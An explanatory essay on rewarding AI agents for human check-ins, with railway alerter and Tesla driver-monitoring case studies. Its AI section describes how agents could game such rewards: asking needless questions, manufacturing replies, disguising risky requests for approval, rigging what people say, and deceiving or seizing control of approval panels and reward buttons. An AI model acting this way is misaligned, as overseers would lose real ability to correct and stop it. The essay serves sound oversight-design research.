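# Rewarding AI agents for checking in with humans, and how such oversight can be gamed

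## What it means to pay an agent for human contact

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or spending money on someone's behalf. People who use agents generally want a person to stay in control of them, so they often rely on check-ins, when the agent asks a person for input or receives it. Some writers on AI safety have suggested rewarding agents during training for checking in, so that they learn to do it habitually.

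People who reward an agent for checking in hope to get oversight, meaning that a person understands what the agent is doing and is able and willing to change or stop it. They will tend to reward the check-ins themselves because those are much easier to count than oversight. But a person can answer forty questions in an afternoon without learning what the agent is doing.

### Rewards and added rewards

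In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward function assigns its behaviour a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. "Pay" and "bonus" are shorthand for this reward, but the agent doesn't receive anything, and a trained agent does not necessarily want reward the way an employee wants wages.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares writing a reward function to designing the scoring for a game. In its account, the designer usually starts with a proxy, a simple function that seems to match what the user wants. The agent finds an easy behaviour that scores well on the proxy but that nobody intended. The designer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats. Raising the reward without delivering what the designer wanted it to measure is called reward hacking.

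A designer who wants more check-ins would add a term to the reward the agent already has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of this technique, known as reward shaping:

$$R'_t = R_t + F_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the original reward at step $t$ and $F_t$ is the addition. Designers mostly use shaping to speed up learning, because a task that rewards the agent only on completion gives it little feedback along the way. For human contact, $F_t$ would be positive whenever the agent has contact with a person. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added component gives the agent one more thing to exploit, so it matters a great deal exactly which interactions $F_t$ rewards.

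### Four things the bonus could count

A designer could give an agent a bonus of size $b$ for asking a human, for getting a reply, for getting an approval, or for getting a reply that improves the outcome.

When an agent is rewarded for **asking**, $F = b \times$ (questions asked). The easiest way to earn this is to ask "Shall I continue?" before every step, even if nobody is listening. The reward table in *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, allows a rough calculation of how large $b$ must be before that happens. The robot gets 1 for correctly going ahead without asking and −1 for going ahead when it should have asked. Each question reduces its reward by $c$, so a necessary question earns $1 - c$ and a needless one earns $-c$. If a question is necessary with probability $p$, asking earns $p - c$ on average and going ahead earns $1 - 2p$. The robot does best to ask when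 $p$ is above $(1 + c)/3$, which is 40% when $c = 0.2$.

If the agent earns a bonus $b$ for asking instead of a penalty, the threshold drops to $(1 - b)/3$, which is about 27% for a bonus of 0.2 and zero for a bonus of 1. A small bonus therefore makes the agent somewhat more cautious, while a bonus as large as the reward for getting a step right makes it ask at every step. That agent has perfect recall, because it asks every question it needs to ask, but its precision, the share of its questions that it needed to ask, may be very low.

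An agent can be rewarded for **getting a reply**, with $F = b \times$ (replies received). This at least requires someone to answer. An easy way to earn the reward is to ask things people can answer without thinking, and an even easier way is to manufacture the reply. The forum post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a website and earns reward for admitting users who give the right password. This works while the bot can only ask for the password. Once it can send any message it likes, the highest-scoring policy is to tell every user the password and then let them in. A commenter replied that knowing a password was always a poor proxy for being someone the owner had authorised.

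Weighing replies by their effect can still reward unhelpful questions. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a question according to how much the reply changes what the agent does next, and identifies a risk it calls open-question reward hacking. A question like "Could you tell me more?" can draw a long answer that changes the agent's behaviour considerably but doesn't contain the order number the agent was missing.

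When an agent is rewarded for **getting an approval**, $F = b \times$ (approvals received). The agent can earn this by requesting permission for things nobody would refuse, and by wording risky requests to look like harmless ones. Ordinary human tendencies make this easier because they weaken review without reducing the number of approvals. Reviewers rubber-stamp requests, approving them without examining them. They habituate, responding less to a signal as it repeats. They also develop automation complacency, monitoring a system poorly once they expect it to work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that frequent or time-pressured approval requests can degrade the quality of review.

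The approval rate, the share of all requests that a person approves, is a bad guide to whether oversight is being gamed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous, so the base rate of danger, the share of requests that are dangerous, is 1%. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and has an approval rate of 99%, while a reviewer who clicks "yes" without looking has an approval rate of 100%. The perfect reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous requests stopped, is 100%, and the other reviewer's is zero.

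Developers can reward an agent for **a reply that improves the outcome**, using $F = b \times$ (score with the reply − score without it). Recent work on clarifying questions mostly aims for something like this. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), rewards a question by how much the exchange raises the likelihood of the correct answer. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives credit for asking only if the final answer is right, and scales that credit by the efficiency of the exchange and by another model's rating of how helpful the questions were. Such rewards can reduce unnecessary questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model rewarded for relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5 on vaguely described software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

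This is the hardest version to game, though an agent could still widen the difference by doing badly without help, for instance by not looking up what it could have found alone. CIGAsk guards against part of this by measuring the gain with a frozen predictor, a separate model that training doesn't change. The bigger problem is that oversight doesn't always help with the task. If a person tells the agent to stop because it shouldn't be doing the task at all, the task score goes down, and this valuable check-in earns a negative bonus unless the score also counts the harm avoided. CIGAsk also trains the agent with a simulated user that has access to the correct intent, so the agent never encounters a tired or distracted person in training.

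### Why anyone would want to do this

One argument for rewarding agents that check in with humans is that language models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can recognise ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous ("Who was the president?" without a year). When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged the ambiguous ones 60 to 80% of the time. When simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered; even the model family that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers raters find useful, and they call for rewards that favour clarifying questions. The models they tested are old, from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generations.

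It isn't clear that newer agents have overcome this problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 48 tasks in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools). When the researchers blurred or removed the restrictions on what an agent was allowed to do, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73. The compliance figure is a bit unfair to the agents, since they can't be expected to follow an unstated rule, but they could have asked. The researchers also estimated that fully answering the questions the agents did ask would mainly have helped them finish incomplete tasks, and most of the violations would have remained. Agents seem to ask when they're stuck, and much less when they might be exceeding their permissions. A reward for check-ins could in principle correct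 this. Coding agents also guess instead of asking, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains against this habit with a reward on each request for help.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) proved that, in the setting they study, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also earns high reward, with an average shortfall against the best possible behaviour that shrinks towards zero. Such caution therefore need not reduce reward much in the long run, even while the agent becomes self-sufficient.

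The more ambitious hope is that rewarding contact will change an agent's motives. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can interrupt, which gives a capable agent a reason to avoid people who might. An agent that wants human input has less reason to avoid them. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. That objective is much broader than frequent contact, though, because it targets people's power to correct the model.

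### Proposals from the alignment forums

The most literal versions of this idea come from forums where researchers and amateurs discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. One amateur proposal keeps the usual reward for finishing a task and adds modifiers for safety, transparency and intent. The transparency modifier rises when the AI flags a risk and defers to human review instead of acting. Drawing on experience in a café, the author argues that an employee with the authority to change the coffee beans still does better to consult the owners, because not doing so breaks trust. A second, smaller model looks for risks the AI failed to report and cuts the AI's reward when it finds them. The author also warns that a model could learn to imitate openness by predicting what people want to hear, or become so cautious that it asks humans to make decisions it could safely make itself.

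*Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* proposes making the reward of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board) depend on continuing human approval. Every set number of days, the AI receives a punishment of −1 by default. A panel can replace it with a reward of +1, by a consensus of perhaps 90%, and commits to doing so only if the AI has done nothing horrible. The AI would then lose its reward if it killed everyone or seized control. The main objection was that a very capable system would deceive the panel, corrupt its members, take actions that look good but quietly make later bad ones easier, or just accept the punishment. The proposer responded by suggesting cryptographic signatures on the signal and panellists who meet in person and interrogate one another. Those measures might make a vote harder to hijack, but they don't prevent a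 panel from voting "yes" every time out of habit.

*a fresh take on motivating ai* describes a similar mechanism on a smaller scale, an energy meter that refills when users are satisfied and shuts the AI down when it reaches zero. Its author expected such an AI to beg for likes, and suggested capping how much any one answer can add to the meter and having trained reviewers do hidden checks.

Another author analysed the purest form of payment by approval, an AI that wants a person to press a reward button, and called it a terrible plan. The plan is attractive because the motive should be easy to instil. A button press is conspicuous and comes right before the reward, so the AI would soon come to want it, much as a person gets hooked on a drug. The owner could then promise a press in return for useful work and have lawyers and accountants check the results. In the replies, one sceptic doubted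 that a clever system would go on wanting the press, since addicts often wish they didn't want the drug. Another commenter saw a possible benefit for an interim period, because systems that chase reward might scheme less over the long run. The author raises a more serious objection, that an AI that wants the press gains by seizing the button, or by manipulating or removing whoever controls it. The author doesn't think hiding the button would save the plan, because the AI would then learn to value seeming to do the task.

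An example in the replies to *why we want unbiased learning processes* shows how a bonus for asking can fail. Suppose "ask the human whether to do X" always scores 2 points more than "do X", and an agent that learns what people value from their reactions is considering giving someone heroin. If it goes ahead without asking, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7, so it scores 5. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1, so it scores 1. Asking is worth 2 points more under either set of values, but the agent gives the heroin without asking because that scores 5 instead of 1.

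This problem depends on the agent learning its reward function while pursuing it, and a fixed reward function would avoid it. But the underlying weakness is more general, because the agent's actions help determine what the person says. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent can steer its expected result. Their example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother, who will recommend banking, rather than the father, who will recommend medicine. A bonus for consulting a parent wouldn't change this, since the child would collect it whichever parent it asked.

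In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested requiring an AI to get approval before any consequential action, instead of rewarding it for doing so. This is the only one of these ideas aimed squarely at rubber-stamping, because the person must understand the action's reasons, benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay". The AI may therefore have to teach them the background and perhaps quiz them. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. It slows everything down, so there would be heavy pressure to drop it, and regulators might use it to keep AI out of jobs it could do well. If a developer rewarded the AI when people passed its quizzes, the AI would also score best by giving easy ones.

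### What researchers have actually built

Nobody seems to have published a training system that gives an agent a fixed reward for every contact with a person as a safety measure. The closest is probably *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha et al., 2025). Its agent should carry out benign requests directly, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm when an ambiguous request calls for a sensitive tool. In that last case, the agent may act only if the user agrees, and its reward depends on whether it asked for confirmation and whether it ran the action. The agent is therefore rewarded for checking in only in a defined class of situations, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the user read the confirmation request.

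Other researchers have tended to penalize agents for asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the example of a smart lock deciding whether to let in a guest. An agent that asks only at the two risky moments has an expected reward of about +21. One that never asks has an expected reward of −32, mostly because of violations. One that always asks has an expected reward of −18, because the penalties for interaction add up and the system sometimes halts before finishing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives similar policy advice. It says people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the action is.

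Evidence about a flat bonus therefore has to come from close analogues, where somebody required contact, penalized it, or rewarded something similar. Some of these are older than AI agents. Many locomotives carry an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm after a period without driver action and brakes the train if nobody responds, and some partly automated cars check for hands on the wheel. In these cases the machine requires contact from the person, so they can show how people come to satisfy a check without staying attentive, but not what an agent would learn to do for a reward. Better evidence on that comes from agents trained to ask for help and models trained on human approval.

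## Train drivers and the devices that check they are awake

Railways required regular contact from a person long before anyone thought of rewarding a machine for seeking it. A freight train can run for miles with nobody attending to it, so a device in the cab stops the train unless the engineer (the North American term for a train driver) keeps showing that they are there. The device detects a foot on a pedal, a hand on a lever or a finger on a button. The railway infers from this that the engineer is awake and watching the line, and investigators of several fatal collisions have had to work out how that inference could be wrong.

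### How the pedal and the alerter work

The simpler device is the dead-man's pedal, which the engineer has to hold down while the train is moving. The pedal keeps a valve shut on a pipe of compressed air that runs the length of the train. If the engineer's foot comes off, the valve opens, air escapes, and the drop in pressure brakes the train to a stop. This works well if the engineer collapses out of the seat, but less well if the engineer falls asleep with a foot on the pedal, because the weight of a sleeping leg may be enough to hold it down.

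An alerter responds to movement instead of steady pressure. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail-safety regulator, describes how it works in its advisory *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015). A timer restarts whenever the engineer works the controls. If it runs out, an alarm sounds in the cab. The engineer can cancel the alarm by moving a control or pressing a reset button. The button is there because an engineer on open track may have no reason to touch the controls for minutes at a time. If the engineer does neither, the alerter cuts the power to idle and applies the brakes.

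Exact timings for one model, the Pulse Sentry II, appear in NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991). The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. On that model, the engineer could restart the timer with the throttle, any of three brakes, the horn, the bell, the direction lever or the sander (which drops sand on the rails for grip), or by touching a switch on the console. When the timer ran out, a warning light flashed faster and faster for about 10 seconds. A whistle then blew for 10 seconds, and air took another 7 to 10 seconds to bleed out of a valve before the brakes came on. The quiet period before the light depended on speed:

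| Speed | Quiet period | Last action to braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3 mph | about 20 s | about 47–50 s |
| 3 to 40 mph | 60 s | 87–90 s |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 80–83 s |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 67–70 s |

Above 40 mph, the quiet period $T$ in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed $v$ in miles per hour. The distance the train covers in that time is therefore the same at any such speed:

$$d = v \times \frac{T}{3600} = v \times \frac{2400/v}{3600} = \frac{2}{3}\ \text{mile}$$

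With the warning period included, a train at 45 mph with a sleeping engineer travels about a mile before its brakes start to work, and it needs more distance to stop. A shorter timer would catch a sleeping engineer sooner but would also interrupt one who is awake more often.

The alerter has a clear advantage over the pedal because an engineer who is busy driving resets it without doing anything extra, and gets alerts only during quiet stretches. Its drawback is that a very small movement is enough to reset it.

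### Weights on the pedal

On February 8, 1986, a westbound Canadian National freight, Train 413, ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and collided with an eastbound passenger train, killing 23 people. The crews' unions wanted the signals examined thoroughly, and the commission of inquiry did so. Investigators compared the dispatcher's computer records with the relay positions that a signal maintainer had noted in a trackside hut soon after the crash. Canadian National then replayed the morning's commands through the system. The freight crew had passed a warning signal and then a signal showing three red lights, and outside engineers concluded that no single fault could have turned that signal green.

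The crew had therefore failed to respond, and the dead-man's pedal had not stopped the train. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) describes a practice of holding the pedal down with a weight. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone had done this on Train 413. An engineer could also have dozed off with a foot on the pedal, so the collision is better evidence that the pedal was easy to defeat than that defeating it caused the deaths.

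A weight defeats the pedal. It keeps the valve shut more reliably than a person, who shifts and gets tired. If a railway had judged its engineers by how steadily they held the pedal, those who used weights would have scored highest.

The engineers who did this probably weren't planning to sleep. Holding the pedal down for hours is uncomfortable, and a weight relieves that every day, while the pedal helps only on the rare day when something goes wrong. A check that takes constant effort gives even careful people a reason to get rid of it. NTSB investigators gave a similar explanation for tampering on American railways. They found that earlier alerters had all required engineers to do things that were intrusive or interfered with driving, so engineers often disabled them.

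### Answering the alarm half asleep

At about 3:13 a.m. on August 9, 1990, Norfolk Southern train 188 was moving through a siding at Sugar Valley, Georgia, where it should have stopped to let another freight train pass on the main line. It ran past the signal at the end of the siding and hit the other train, and three people died. Train 188 had a newer alerter that nobody had disabled, and technicians who later tested it found that it worked as designed.

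The engineer of train 188 had been awake for more than 17 hours. He testified that he called out the signal as "all stop" as the train approached it and that the conductor beside him repeated the words, but neither of them stopped the train. The next thing the engineer remembered was seeing the signal and the other train's headlight, and he could only suppose that he had nodded off in between.

NTSB investigators thought the engineer had probably either been distracted or had a microsleep, a lapse of a few seconds to a few minutes that the sleeper may not notice. They drew on testimony from an earlier rail accident investigation, in which Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep loss, said that a sleeping person can still tell sounds and lights apart and react by reflex to a familiar one. In a dark cab, the alerter's light was bright enough for the engineer to perceive through closed eyelids. He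 knew the light well and how to respond to it, so he might have touched the reset switch without really waking up. The NTSB formally found that he "could have" cancelled the alerter in his sleep.

It's less clear that he did. The investigators reasoned that the alerter must have gone off again before the crash, because the event recorder showed no control movements after he set the throttle to position 6, about 2,500 feet from the point of collision. At its average speed of 27 mph, the train would have covered that distance in about 63 seconds, and the warning light was due after 60. But the engineer applied the emergency brake 9.5 seconds before impact, only about 54 seconds after he moved the throttle, so the light may never have come on. The distances are approximate and the margin is only a few seconds, so the investigators could still be right.

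The throttle movement itself is stronger evidence of the problem. The investigators considered it the engineer's last reset of the alerter, and they also thought it was a mistake. At that point an alert engineer would have put the throttle in idle so that the train could coast to a stop before the signal. This engineer left it at 6, apparently to hold his speed at 25 mph. The alerter's timer restarted just as it would have for the right movement, so the error let the train run unsupervised for another minute.

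A collision at Delia, Kansas, in 1997 suggests how much a drowsy person can do by habit. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), a letter to the rail regulator, describes the engineer of a locomotive without an alerter, who probably fell asleep in a siding. The crew of an oncoming train flashed their headlight and called him repeatedly on the radio, but got no reply. He may have woken when they sounded their horn, because he dimmed his headlight, the normal courtesy when two trains meet. But he didn't brake, and he died in the collision.

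### The search for an alerter that requires thought

After the Sugar Valley collision, the NTSB wanted an alerter that an engineer could reset only with a "cognitive" response, one that takes conscious thought. It did not specify the response, but entering the colour of the last signal would presumably have qualified.

The board made the argument in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), addressed to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), but its numbered recommendation was much vaguer. There the board asked the FRA to "explore the parameters of an optimum alerter system". The FRA at first pursued the more specific idea. In 1993 it told the board that it had awarded two contracts for proposals to modify existing alerters so that engineers couldn't reset them by reflex.

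The work stopped before anyone had tested a prototype. The contractor withdrew because it thought the market was too small. The FRA attributed this to its own announced support for positive train separation, an automatic system that would keep trains apart whatever their crews did. A railway expecting that system had little reason to buy a better alerter. In August 1997 the FRA asked the board to close the recommendation, arguing that the new system and a fatigue programme dealt with the underlying problem. The board closed it that November but marked the FRA's response unacceptable, because it expected many lines to lack automatic separation for years.

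The NTSB was more direct in its 1999 letter, asking the FRA to require "a cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every line without automatic separation. The board made a matching request to Union Pacific, the railway involved at Delia.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes what happened to both requests. The FRA replied in 2000 that it had issued rules requiring a working dead-man device or alerter on passenger trains without automatic separation. Those rules didn't cover freight trains or require a cognitive response. Union Pacific replied that the alerters it was installing were already "cognitive", but conceded that their "level of cognition is not optimal" and that nothing better was on the market. The board accepted this answer in 2001. In 2002 it also closed its request to the FRA, after concluding that the kind of device it wanted did not exist.

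By 2007 the NTSB was asking the FRA only to require ordinary alerters on lines without automatic train control, although engineers could still reset every alerter then in use by reflex. The request followed a 2005 collision between two freight trains at Anding, Mississippi, that killed all four crew members. The locomotive that ran the red signal had no alerter. The NTSB argued that repetition would make up for the weakness of any single check. That locomotive's crew had about 4 minutes after passing the first warning signal, during which an alerter would have gone off four or five times. The NTSB thought it unlikely that an engineer could cancel that many alarms by reflex without becoming more aware.

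That seems plausible for a brief lapse, since each alarm is another chance to wake up. But the board cited no experiment that tested it, and more alarms may not always be better, because they give an engineer more practice at cancelling them and are more of a nuisance to someone who is awake. A truly cognitive alerter would have had a similar drawback, since an engineer entering the colour of the last signal isn't looking for the next one. The board had found that engineers tampered with devices that interfered with driving.

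### When the horn reset the alerter

The collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, exposed a different weakness. At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed two yellow warning signals and a red one, then hit a northbound freight train head-on. The crash killed both men on the southbound train and seriously injured both men on the other.

Train engineers in the United States have to sound the horn as they approach a road crossing, in a pattern of two long blasts, one short and one long. Many locomotives have a horn sequencer, which repeats the pattern automatically once the engineer switches it on, often with a foot pedal. Sounding the horn is a normal control action, so it resets the alerter. The factory had wired the sequencer on the southbound train's lead locomotive, and on about 40 others from the same series, so that every blast reset the alerter, including the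 automatic ones. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said in ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* that the alerters were treating automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

The crash destroyed the lead locomotive's event recorder, so investigators reconstructed the last few minutes from a recorder and camera on the locomotive behind it. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the engineer switched on the sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before impact, and it ran for 4 minutes and 6 seconds. He made one throttle change in that time. He then switched the horn off. The agency says this was 44 seconds before impact, although its own times give 47. The train hit at 45 mph. At that speed the alerter's timer runs for 53 seconds, which is longer than either figure, so any useful warning had to come while the horn was still sounding.

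Sources differ on how many warnings the horn suppressed. The Federal Railroad Administration identified two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and then applied the brakes. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2016), reporting on the board's final meeting about the crash, said the crew would have had at least three warnings. The two counts may be compatible. On this type of locomotive, the alarm was 10 seconds of lights followed by 10 seconds of lights and sound, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). With the 53-second timer, a full cycle lasts 73 seconds. Three cycles fit in 4 minutes and 6 seconds if nobody touches the controls, but the throttle change would have restarted the timer partway through. Either way, a single unanswered alarm would have put the brakes on.

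The Federal Railroad Administration said it could not determine whether an alarm would have saved anyone, and that the evidence didn't rule out the engineer also having reset the alerter by hand. The NTSB gave the sequencer more weight in its final account, *Railroad Accident Report*. It determined that both men had fallen asleep because of the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnea, the conductor's irregular schedule and the time of night. It listed the sequencer as a contributing factor because the device had "negated the operation" of the alerter.

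The two agencies disagreed about whether the crew was tired. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* concluded that fatigue was not probable for either man on the southbound train. It relied on software that estimates a person's effectiveness from their work history and sleep, and that assumes default sleep settings for employees who don't supply their own. Both men died in the crash, so neither could supply his. The software could easily miss poor sleep due to apnea, so the board's explanation is more convincing. The engineer did switch off the horn less than a minute before the crash, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with that explanation, but Sugar Valley and Delia show that one routine movement isn't much evidence of being awake.

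The same FRA report describes another sign that something was wrong. Shortly before the collision, the crew of a work train inspected the southbound freight as it passed, and their conductor radioed that it looked fine but didn't get the reply he would normally expect. The missing reply was arguably better evidence of the freight crew's state than anything the alerter had registered, because an automatic horn can't answer a radio call.

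Federal rules already prohibited this kind of reset on newer locomotives. Under 49 CFR 229.140, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published in 2012, the engineer must act directly to restart the timer, either by operating certain controls or by pressing the manual reset. Moving the horn handle counts as direct action, but the later blasts of an automatic sequence don't, because the engineer initiates only the first. The rule applied from June 10, 2013 to locomotives entering service for the first time and travelling faster than 25 mph. Older ones had until January 1, 2017 to comply, so the rule did not yet cover the locomotives at issue, which were more than 20 years old. After the crash, Union Pacific modified the whole series, and the FRA recommended that every freight railway check for any system that could reset an alerter without direct action by the engineer.

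The rule was a real fix and an easy one, because a railway can trace the wiring to find out whether a person has to cause each reset. It would have restored the alerter at Hoxie. But tracing the wiring can't show whether the engineer was thinking, and a reflex touch on the reset button still satisfies the rule because it is a direct action by the engineer.

### Whether engineers get used to the alarm

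Reflex responses could become more common with experience. Someone who cancels the same alarm dozens of times a day may get used to it and stop taking in what it means. The evidence from railways is thin and at first seems contradictory.

In 2004, Pasquini, Rizzo and Save studied a case in Italy in which a train driver had missed a stop signal despite a warning sound that he had to acknowledge by pressing a button. The literature review in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that many experienced drivers rested a finger on the button, ready to silence the warning as soon as it began. Many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning. Pasquini and colleagues blamed the system more than the drivers, because its warnings were typically uninformative and inaccurate, and silencing them removed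 a distraction.

Unlike an alerter, the Italian device gave warnings about signals, so an engineer who acknowledged a warning without looking missed information, much like someone who approves a software prompt without reading it. An alerter's alarm contains no information about the line ahead and requires only a response, so an engineer can do everything required without thinking.

Ozdemir and colleagues then looked for habituation in American engineers in a study for the FRA. Nine engineers, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, each drove a simulated freight train along a 300-mile route for several hours. The first engineer's session was a trial, so the analysis covered the other eight. The researchers measured how long each engineer took to press the alerter button, and they played an unfamiliar tone at intervals.

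The tone was meant to distinguish habituation from tiredness. A new sound interrupts habituation, so the response to the old sound recovers, whereas a tired person keeps slowing down. If the engineers were habituating, they should have answered the first alerter after each new tone faster than the last one before it.

The engineers did not respond faster when the tone changed. Across 288 responses, they took an average of 3.52 seconds to respond to the last alerter before a new tone and 3.75 seconds to respond to the first one after it. This difference was small, not statistically significant, and the opposite of what habituation would predict. Three of the eight engineers showed the predicted pattern and five showed the reverse. None of them let an alarm run long enough for the brakes to come on.

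The researchers called this a pilot study and acknowledged its weaknesses. The sample was only eight people, driving an unfamiliar route under partly unfamiliar rules while strangers watched. Some said afterwards that they had been more attentive than on a normal working day. The engineers were also unintentionally exposed to a tone that a computer played 10 to 13 times per session to remind the experimenter to make radio calls. This roughly doubled the number of unfamiliar sounds in some sessions and may have left the engineers too little time to habituate between them. The researchers recommended repeating the study on real locomotives, with engineers driving their usual routes.

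Another problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the study measured speed. The Italian engineers who kept a finger on the button would have had excellent response times. Habituation should slow people down if it makes them ignore an alarm, but it may speed them up if it makes them cancel the alarm automatically. The simulated alerter began with a silent 5-second countdown on the screen, and the researchers timed responses from the start of the alerter, so the American engineers' average of about 3.7 seconds could mean that they usually pressed before hearing anything. A vigilant engineer would do that, but so would one who had learned to clear the countdown without thinking.

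The study therefore gives little reason to doubt the Italian observations. It shows that engineers in a new setting kept answering the alerter promptly for several hours. A researcher who wanted to find out whether they were still taking anything in would have to interrupt them just after they responded and ask, for instance, what the last signal had been.

### Whether alerters prevent accidents anyway

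An alerter that an engineer can respond to while half asleep may still be much better than nothing. If the engineer is dead, unconscious or in a deep sleep, nobody responds and the brakes come on. The alerter can also wake an engineer who is only dozing. The failures above mostly involve a narrower state, in which the engineer can still make a familiar movement but can't drive.

The NTSB has concluded several times that an alerter would have helped, or might have, on a train that lacked one. After two Conrail trains collided in 1988 with a sleep-deprived crew at fault, it concluded that a state-of-the-art device on the striking train would have stopped the train and prevented the collision. At Delia, it said only that an alerter "may have helped" the engineer stay awake during the 9 minutes and 24 seconds he took to travel through the siding, depending on the device's timer and when he began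 to fall asleep. It also concluded that an alerter may have prevented the collision at Anding, and listed the lack of one as a contributing factor.

These are investigators' judgments about what would have happened, not comparisons of accident rates before and after railways fitted the devices. They are credible because the mechanism is simple. But accident reports are a poor way to estimate the overall benefit, because an engineer who wakes to the alerter's whistle and brakes in time causes no accident to investigate. The reports therefore cover the alerter's failures and the crashes of trains without one, but hardly any of its successes. They also can't show how many engineers cancelled an alarm in their sleep without having an accident.

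The NTSB most wanted a system that didn't depend on the engineer's attention. Positive train control, the later name for automatic separation, tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the train is about to pass a point where it has to stop. Pressing a button can't satisfy it, because it checks what the train is doing, not whether someone is in the seat. The board found that such a system would have prevented the collisions at both Sugar Valley and Hoxie. The FRA had a good case in 1997 for preferring it to a more sophisticated alerter. But the crews at Anding in 2005 and Hoxie in 2014 still didn't have a working version, and the expectation that positive train control was coming had meanwhile removed the market for better alerters.

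Research has moved from asking the engineer for a response to trying to detect fatigue and distraction directly. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) sponsored the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test this approach, called driver state monitoring, in a full-sized locomotive simulator from 2022 to 2024. The researchers reported that the technology has potential but needs further refinement before railways adopt it. Car manufacturers found that a hand on the steering wheel is no better a sign of attention than a foot on a pedal, and they have been trying to solve the same problem.

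## Drivers of partly automated cars and the hands-on-wheel check

A partly automated (Level 2) car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system misses something. The driver may have nothing to do for miles, so the manufacturer needs some sign that the driver is still paying attention, as railways do when they fit alerters. For years, Tesla relied on detecting a hand on the steering wheel.

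### How the car checks for a hand

Tesla's Level 2 system is called Autopilot. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the check on a 2020 Model 3. Sensors in the steering wheel measured torque, the twisting force that a driver applies when turning it. The driver had to move the wheel slightly, because a hand resting on it might not register. Turning a small scroll control on the wheel also counted. If the car detected neither for a while, it began a sequence of warnings:

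| Stage | What the driver saw and heard |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, message to turn the wheel slightly |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing, one short tone |
| 3 | The same icon, two short tones |
| 4 | Large red icon and a continuous tone, while the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, though the car sometimes skipped stages. A nudge at any point before the last stage, called a lockout, ended the sequence.

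By 2018, drivers could buy a device to do this for them. The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 weight according to Electrek, clamped onto the wheel so that the sensor registered a hand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, quotes the seller's description of it as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device" in *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018). In June 2018, NHTSA sent the company a cease-and-desist letter telling it to certify that it had stopped selling the device in the United States.

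The letter dealt with only one product, and the sensor still couldn't distinguish a hand from anything else that pulled on the wheel. Drivers in the study by Mueller and colleagues responded to about 3% of their reminders with a knee or another body part.

### The crashes and the recall

Most drivers didn't need a gadget to pass the check without watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the results of a long investigation into Autopilot. The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set many aside, for instance because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

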